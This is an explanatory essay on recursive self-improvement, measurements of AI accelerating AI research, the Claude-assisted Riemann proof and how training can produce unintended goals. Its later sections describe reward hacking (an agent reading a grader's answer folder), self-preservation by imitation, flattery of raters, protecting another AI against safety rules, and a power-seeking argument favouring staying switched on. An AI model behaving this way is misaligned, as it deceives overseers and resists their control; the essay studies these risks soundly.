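For self-improvement to keep accelerating, AI would also have to predict full-size results from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of full size. If researchers learn to predict results from runs a thousandth of full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. That is a huge gain, but it happens only once, and Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion.

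Davidson points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so researchers could run significantly fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were a tight bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a very low ceiling, but weaker evidence about a loop in which labour grows a millionfold while hardware stays the same, since nobody has observed anything like that.

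Estimates of σ from other industries are hard to apply for the same reason. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A study of American manufacturing found a σ of 0.7, and researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued that a value like that would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than a washing machine factory, because abundant thinking can go into designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early, or finding improvements that need few experiments.

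He still takes the bottleneck seriously. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) by 100,000 in less than a year, despite limited computing power.

### The time each round takes

Taken literally, the growth equation with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of one year implies that doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 15 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this would actually happen, and traces this absurd result to the assumption that improvement is continuous.

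AI improves in rounds. A person or an AI system has to find a change, train or modify a model, and put the result to work before the next round can benefit. If every round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so AI quality cannot become infinite in that period, no matter how much each round adds.

AI can still improve extremely fast. If each round takes three months and the successive gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, AI is 1,024 times as good after one year. Ord's argument therefore rules out the vertical line on the graph but not a steep curve that keeps getting steeper, which he considers the more likely form of an explosion.

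The length of a round also limits how soon the acceleration can begin. Leading training runs can take three months or more, and physical experiments in many other sciences are even slower. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, or by rewriting the harness, as AIDE² did in days. More efficient training would shorten the runs. Ord expects these time savings to reach a limit, after which the period of ever faster growth would probably end.

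### Is the loop strong enough now?

All these conditions concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

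- the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort for a given gain in AI capability
- the gain in AI capability for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Historical data suggest that one more point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes the return to research equal to 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive.

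To see how close AI companies are to this threshold, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

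Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments need computing power too.

However, the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. The economists also list a newer figure for algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold increase each year instead of threefold. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

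Crossing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of faster progress. AI may speed up only some parts of model development, and some parts have little room to improve. For example, if a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

However, the condition assumes a fixed amount of hardware, while companies buy more chips with the revenue and investment that better AI brings in. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop could help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though they expect it to work more slowly.

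In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason is that the 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and each new point probably helps more than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the benefit of the latest point may already exceed 9%.

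## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

The fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff estimated is a weak measure of how much AI speeds up research. Companies and outside evaluators also count code, experiments and hours of agent work, test how often agents complete research tasks, and track how quickly models improve. The speed of improvement matters most for the self-improvement loop but is the hardest for outsiders to check.

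### What researchers report about themselves

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold productivity gain from AI would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including coding, thinking and meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that effect.

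The true effect is hard to measure. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The models in that trial are now very old, and METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI tools had become more helpful by early 2026, but its attempt to measure the change gave only very weak evidence. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't easily say how long each task took, so METR could not time their work reliably.

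Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help show that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. By October, staff voting in informal emoji polls put their average speed-up at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

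### Code, tokens and agent hours

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. It is far from certain that the code meets those conditions, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

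Epoch AI used a method that depends less on the length of the code. It took changes merged into Codex, an OpenAI coding tool whose code is public, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. This is better evidence than a line count, but it concerns product engineering rather than the discovery of better ways to train models.

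OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. A follow-up published on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that the median had reached $2,400 by October.

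These figures measure what goes into research. An agent that spends the night on a bug and fails to fix it adds more than a full workday to the total. Four agents that try the same idea count as much as four that try different ones. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, even though it had paused some training that summer after a security incident. But its computing power had also grown considerably, so agents may not be the reason for the record.

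Faster coding speeds up research only to a limited extent, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. OpenAI therefore expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Use of its agents rose for every kind of research activity between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a very small fraction of what they wrote.

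### How often agents finish the task

Success rates are more informative than usage because failures lower them. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

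OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set and defined this goal, took the measurements and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. The system OpenAI describes is also less autonomous than the research agent in the argument for superintelligence, which decides for itself what to try next. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

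Agents needed a lot of steering even within the well-defined tasks. Over the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Because OpenAI published such results, along with the 25% for serving code, its reports are less likely to be mere advertising. But the method could still mislead. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the open-ended work. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. It can also fall while the agents improve if researchers start assigning harder tasks.

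### Time horizons

METR avoids the problem of self-selected tasks by giving every model a fixed set. It has skilled people do the same tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. In its usual method, it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which we can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, and b describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is one half.

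A model with a horizon of 27 hours would therefore fail half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, so you couldn't rely on it for jobs of that length. The model itself may spend far less than 27 hours on such a task. If b were 1, it would complete 80% of the tasks that take people six and three-quarter hours, and 96% of those that take one hour.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On the study's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or outperformed the skilled people METR tested.

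The exact figures are uncertain. In February, METR's Joel Becker said the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements because the range of plausible values for a recent model was extremely wide (Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). Such errors affect estimates for individual models much more than the trend across many models.

The trend is very fast, but it doesn't clearly show that progress is speeding up. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. So far growth has neither slowed nor clearly sped up, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

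A more serious limitation is that most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and Salvaggio points out that developers train models heavily on such tasks. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

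Salvaggio describes an experiment that comes closer to everyday research. Agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results. The people who wrote the papers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but were very poor at the rest. They used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

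Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so judgement may be lagging behind. For now, though, a 27-hour horizon measures performance on work that somebody has already specified.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the central question more directly by estimating how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. METR did the work at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not try out the unreleased models itself.

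The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists the estimates of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
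| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 |

The interval around 1.9 makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit. If many tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, a small real improvement lets a model pass all of them at once, and its score can jump. Whether that jump counts as a burst of progress depends on how the index adjusts for this clustering.

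METR's overall judgement was also uncertain. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Newer, unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. But Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger.

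A doubled pace could have causes other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before they answer, so a new training method may already have nearly doubled the pace once. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one, but it could have a similar cause.

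METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training as an alternative explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance as of October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

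The 80% figure is the hardest of METR's figures to assess because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the details could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

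Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. Still, METR's severe review of the February risk report suggests that it is willing to displease Anthropic.

The company also had a reason to play down the acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. A confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Chan and Huamani's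 *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR told readers that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

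Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before on well-specified tasks, partly because of AI. How much AI contributes is much less certain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

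### From a doubled pace to a date

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She attributes progress to more computing power for training and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to provide half of the growth. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

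Better algorithms, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can replace each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times as much, equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

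Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If algorithms provide half the growth, METR's low figure of 1.3 would imply a labour speed-up of about 2.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Its high figure of 3 would imply 25. Almost any answer from the polls would have fallen within that range.

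Predicting a date for superintelligence from this speed-up depends on whether the gains compound. Cotra argues that if better AI keeps speeding up the researchers, who then produce better AI sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each gain speeds up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, which is the condition in the growth equation. METR's data do not settle whether this condition holds. They show one change from a slower pace to a faster one, over about a year, which could be the start of a runaway acceleration or the result of a single large boost from AI.

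Cotra's partial answer to this is that human staff numbers grow at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. If the doubled pace lasts several years, that would be good evidence that AI's contribution is rising. A few months would not be enough, since a one-off boost could also sustain faster progress for a while.

Salvaggio doubts that the word "self" belongs in "self-improvement", because what improves at Anthropic is a company, including its people, chips and hiring as well as its models. This objection has little bearing on today's pace, since a loop that includes people can still speed up. It matters more for the extrapolation, because compounding at the rate Cotra describes would require AI to take over more and more of the work that people still do, including choosing what to investigate. Salvaggio thinks that many copies of one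 model, left to themselves, would converge on the same ideas. The four agents in Athanor showed some of this tendency when they all settled on the same dataset within an hour, but they also shared a useful fix that only one of them had found.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

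Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends on that speed-up continuing and extending to tasks that require judgement, where METR's tests found models weakest. Revising the forecast was reasonable because the acceleration surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has studied these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. But the new dates don't independently support Cotra's, because both forecasts rely on evidence from inside a single company, and two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, commented on her essay before she published it.

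## Whether faster AI research would lead to superintelligence

An AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would be superhuman in one field, much as AlphaGo is at Go, but it would not yet be a superintelligence. The argument's fourth step is that the gains would spread to nearly all intellectual work, including work where it takes years to find out whether an idea was good.

### Speed, copies, memory and quality

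There is no obvious reason why AI should stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, but a data centre has neither limit. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours: by thinking faster, by combining many minds into one system, or by thinking better.

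Copying matters because human experts take so long to train. Every new surgeon needs decades of schooling and practice. A developer with one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can also share what they learn. If one works out how to diagnose a rare disease, the developer can add the method to notes that all the others read, or train it into the next version.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and that each copy thinks ten times as fast as a human researcher. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760. In one year, the copies do

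10,000 × 10 × (8,760 / 2,000) = 438,000

researcher-years of work. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If we take 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 researcher-years, which the copies would complete in about five and a half months.

A hundred thousand copies at human speed would do the same total work, but they would be slower at anything that has to happen in order. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, extra copies wouldn't help. Ten working years of such reasoning would take a fast copy about 12 weeks and a human-speed copy more than two years.

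This calculation assumes that every copy is as good as a human researcher and never has to wait for an experiment. It also assumes that the copies neither duplicate each other's work nor share blind spots.

Quality of thought is harder to measure. A thousand amateur chess players who vote on every move would almost certainly lose to the world champion. To think better than people in this sense, AI would have to find ideas that many capable people have spent a long time looking for without success.

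### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

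Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. In the announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas that he had seen in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right full-scale counterpart of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did most of the hardest later work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

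Nobody could check such a proof by reading it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a second, day and night, a reader would need more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how people checked it instead:

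- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted every step of the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those programs took less than 28 minutes. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

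People still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein (2026) is writing a readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the problem to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) says the goal of mathematics is understanding rather than being first to prove something.

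Alpöge's part in the work is the main reason to be cautious about what the result implies. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That may well be right about this proof, but Torres also lists a *Quanta* report that OpenAI got most of the hundreds of mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each. AI can therefore do a good deal of original mathematics with very little guidance, although by mid-November nobody had run the full set of Lean checks on many of those results.

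*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the suspicion that AI has solved only those famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good reply for mathematics, but it doesn't tell us much about fields that have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

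### Where checking is slow or impossible

Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics, a model can make any number of attempts and a computer can reject the bad ones, but a planner can't try many versions of the same wedding to see which one the guests prefer.

Laboratory sciences do have reliable tests, but these are expensive. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it stays much the same, so hypotheses will pile up waiting for laboratory tests. Computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but chemists still have to make the materials and measure them. In particle physics, a test may require a machine that takes years to build.

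Medical research is also slowed by the need to find patients for trials. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. Better AI could make recruitment harder. If it finds a treatment that suits only one patient in a hundred, researchers would have to find 1,000 trial participants among 100,000 people with the disease.

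Tomašev and colleagues consider two ways around this bottleneck. AI could search existing medical records, but these generally show only that two things occur together, not that one causes the other. It could also run simulations, but these are often crude, and agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let a useless result score highly. The researchers recommend using simulations as a filter to reduce the number of real experiments. Such bottlenecks can also ease over time, as the cost of sequencing a human genome has, falling by several orders of magnitude.

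An AI could become superintelligent even if experiments stayed slow, because slow experiments also hold back the human scientists it would have to surpass. It could outdo the best drug researchers by choosing better drugs to test, without running trials any faster. If one candidate in ten succeeds today and an AI could raise that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Each trial would still take years, however, so it would take years to find out whether the AI was that good, and the AI would have to wait just as long for results to learn from.

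Taste, or knowing which questions are worth asking, is even harder to test. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders rated AI-generated ideas. It has collected over 4,000 rated ideas, but its researchers still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

A model might learn to predict such ratings without any explanation. In 2013, IBM built a program that scored recipes for novelty and likely pleasantness, and chefs judged many of the results new and good. But cooks can taste a dish the same evening, while researchers may need decades to judge a research direction. A model trained on today's ratings would also learn today's prejudices about what is worth studying.

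Law and government often have no test, even a slow one, of whether a decision worked. If a country reforms its pension system and poverty among old people falls, economists may disagree for years about whether the reform caused it. People would struggle to show that an AI was better than the best human experts at such work, even if it was.

### Whether AI has to be better at everything

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that AI does not need to match or exceed all human abilities to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them." For example, an AI that finds security flaws faster than anyone can fix them could do enormous damage even if it performs poorly at other tasks. Pachocki adds that as AI overtakes people in more respects, its capabilities become harder to judge.

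The demand for built-in safety therefore doesn't depend on evidence that AI can master every field. But Pachocki's point doesn't support the fourth step, because a system that surpasses people at enough things to be dangerous may still fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, goes further and argues that AI doesn't have to be better at everything to make itself better at everything. That would support the fourth step if progress in AI research carries over to the other fields.

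### The pace of people and organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they reject both the idea that superintelligence would simply remove obstacles such as clinical trials and the habit of treating those obstacles as fixed. They argue that once trials are identified as the bottleneck, the next question is whether regulators could safely make them faster, for instance by accepting more tests run on computers.

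Their argument about pace mainly concerns AI's effects. A diagnostic system doesn't get worse at diagnosis if a hospital takes five years to adopt it. Similarly, superintelligence could exist in a laboratory well before most people noticed a difference in their lives. Slow adoption could limit ability somewhat, because developers would have fewer real cases to learn from. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended his view of AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, but he made an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

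Kapoor and colleagues' other argument applies more directly to the fourth step. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading agents. The group plans to repeat these tests with newer models, and the gap could close quickly. Still, the tests involved AI research itself, the field in which AI must excel first for the superintelligence argument to hold.

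### Can checkable research improve the rest?

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Better AI could then improve at tasks that are hard to test. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that leaps in mathematics are likely to lead to leaps in AI research, but he doesn't think this makes a catastrophe more likely. He thinks it is lucky for safety that superhuman research has arrived before AI that can act with broad autonomy in the world.

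Much of AI research can be scored, but the scores are less conclusive than a check in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is true. A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a real improvement, as the reward hacking by AIDE²'s agents showed. There is no quick way to score the choice of research direction.

Even if an AI system scored perfectly on AI research, that alone would not produce an excellent judge or diplomat. Developers mostly improve the abilities they can measure, and they choose which ones to work on first. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but prioritizes AI research, including alignment research.

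However, progress in AI has not required a separate test for every skill. Pretraining made models better at law and medicine without anyone writing an automatic test for good legal advice, because knowledge of almost every subject helps a model predict text. An improved training method could again help in many fields at once. Humans also develop judgement from sparse feedback. A good judge may hear only a few thousand cases in a career, and higher courts review only some of them. Slow and expensive tests would be a much smaller obstacle if AI research found a way for models to learn as much from as little feedback. The Riemann proof is not evidence of such a method, because mathematics is the field where feedback is most plentiful and easiest to get.

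## Why training for results can produce goals nobody chose

Training on feedback improves whatever the feedback measures, which may differ from what developers want. The argument's fifth step is that systems trained this way may pursue outcomes nobody intended. Goal-directed behaviour that arises from training without any designer specifying it is called implicit agency. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces it to both stages of training. He uses words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight, without implying that the system is conscious.

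### From imitation to reward

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text written by people who had goals. Suppose it has to continue a story in which a manager tells an assistant that a replacement starts on Monday. Likely continuations include the assistant pleading, bargaining or secretly copying files, because people have written many such scenes. A model that predicts text well must be able to produce these continuations, so it can pick up a pattern of self-preservation without being rewarded for it. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could also explain misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI system.

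Post-training then adds reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It scores an action by what follows from it, so it selects outputs for their effects, whereas pretraining scores a predicted word by whether it matches what somebody wrote.

Training can reward a model for its effects on people. When human raters supply the score, an answer that tells them what they want to hear often scores higher than a true one, and Bengio says this is why chatbots flatter their users. The model stops receiving rewards when training ends, but it continues to behave as if it were still receiving them.

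### A score that comes apart from its purpose

Suppose a company trains a research agent by having it improve spam filters. The score for each attempt is the percentage of 1,000 test messages that the new filter sorts correctly. An honest attempt scores 92. However, the agent can open the folder that contains the correct answers, and a filter that looks them up scores 100.

At first the agent cheats by opening the folder in one attempt out of 100. If each round of training doubles the odds of this higher-scoring behaviour, they rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, and the agent cheats in more than half of its attempts. After 14 rounds it cheats in over 99% of attempts. Its average score is then almost perfect, but its filters are useless on new mail.

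Checking for cheats helps only if it catches enough of them. If the company gives a zero whenever it catches the agent cheating, cheating earns 100 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of getting caught. This is less than 92 only if p is above 8%. A check that recognises only one kind of cheating also gives an advantage to the kinds it misses.

So far, the agent may have learned only to open one folder. But developers train agents on thousands of tasks, each with different weak points. One habit that helps in many of them is finding out how the score is calculated and what would change it. An agent with that habit will look for the grader in situations its developers never thought of, which is much closer to having a goal. The kernels that AIDE²'s agents wrote show that a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure, but they don't show agents learning a general habit of looking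 for the grader.

### The argument for instrumental goals

Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals builds on a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A system that is switched off, for example, cannot finish any task. Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

Their model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that leads to another state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing that earns the highest total, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Leaving out some technical adjustments, the power of a state s is

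power(s) = average over R of V*_R(s)

where V*_R(s) is the most that an agent starting from s can earn if R is the reward function. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

For example, suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that its reward depends only on the final state, not on how long the agent takes to reach it. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 for being switched off and 0.75 for staying on, because an agent that stays on can pick the best of three.

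If being off is best under a reward function, swapping the number for "off" with the number for any one of the other three states makes staying on best. Each such reward function therefore has three counterparts for which staying on is best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions. With 99 other final states, it would be optimal for 99%.

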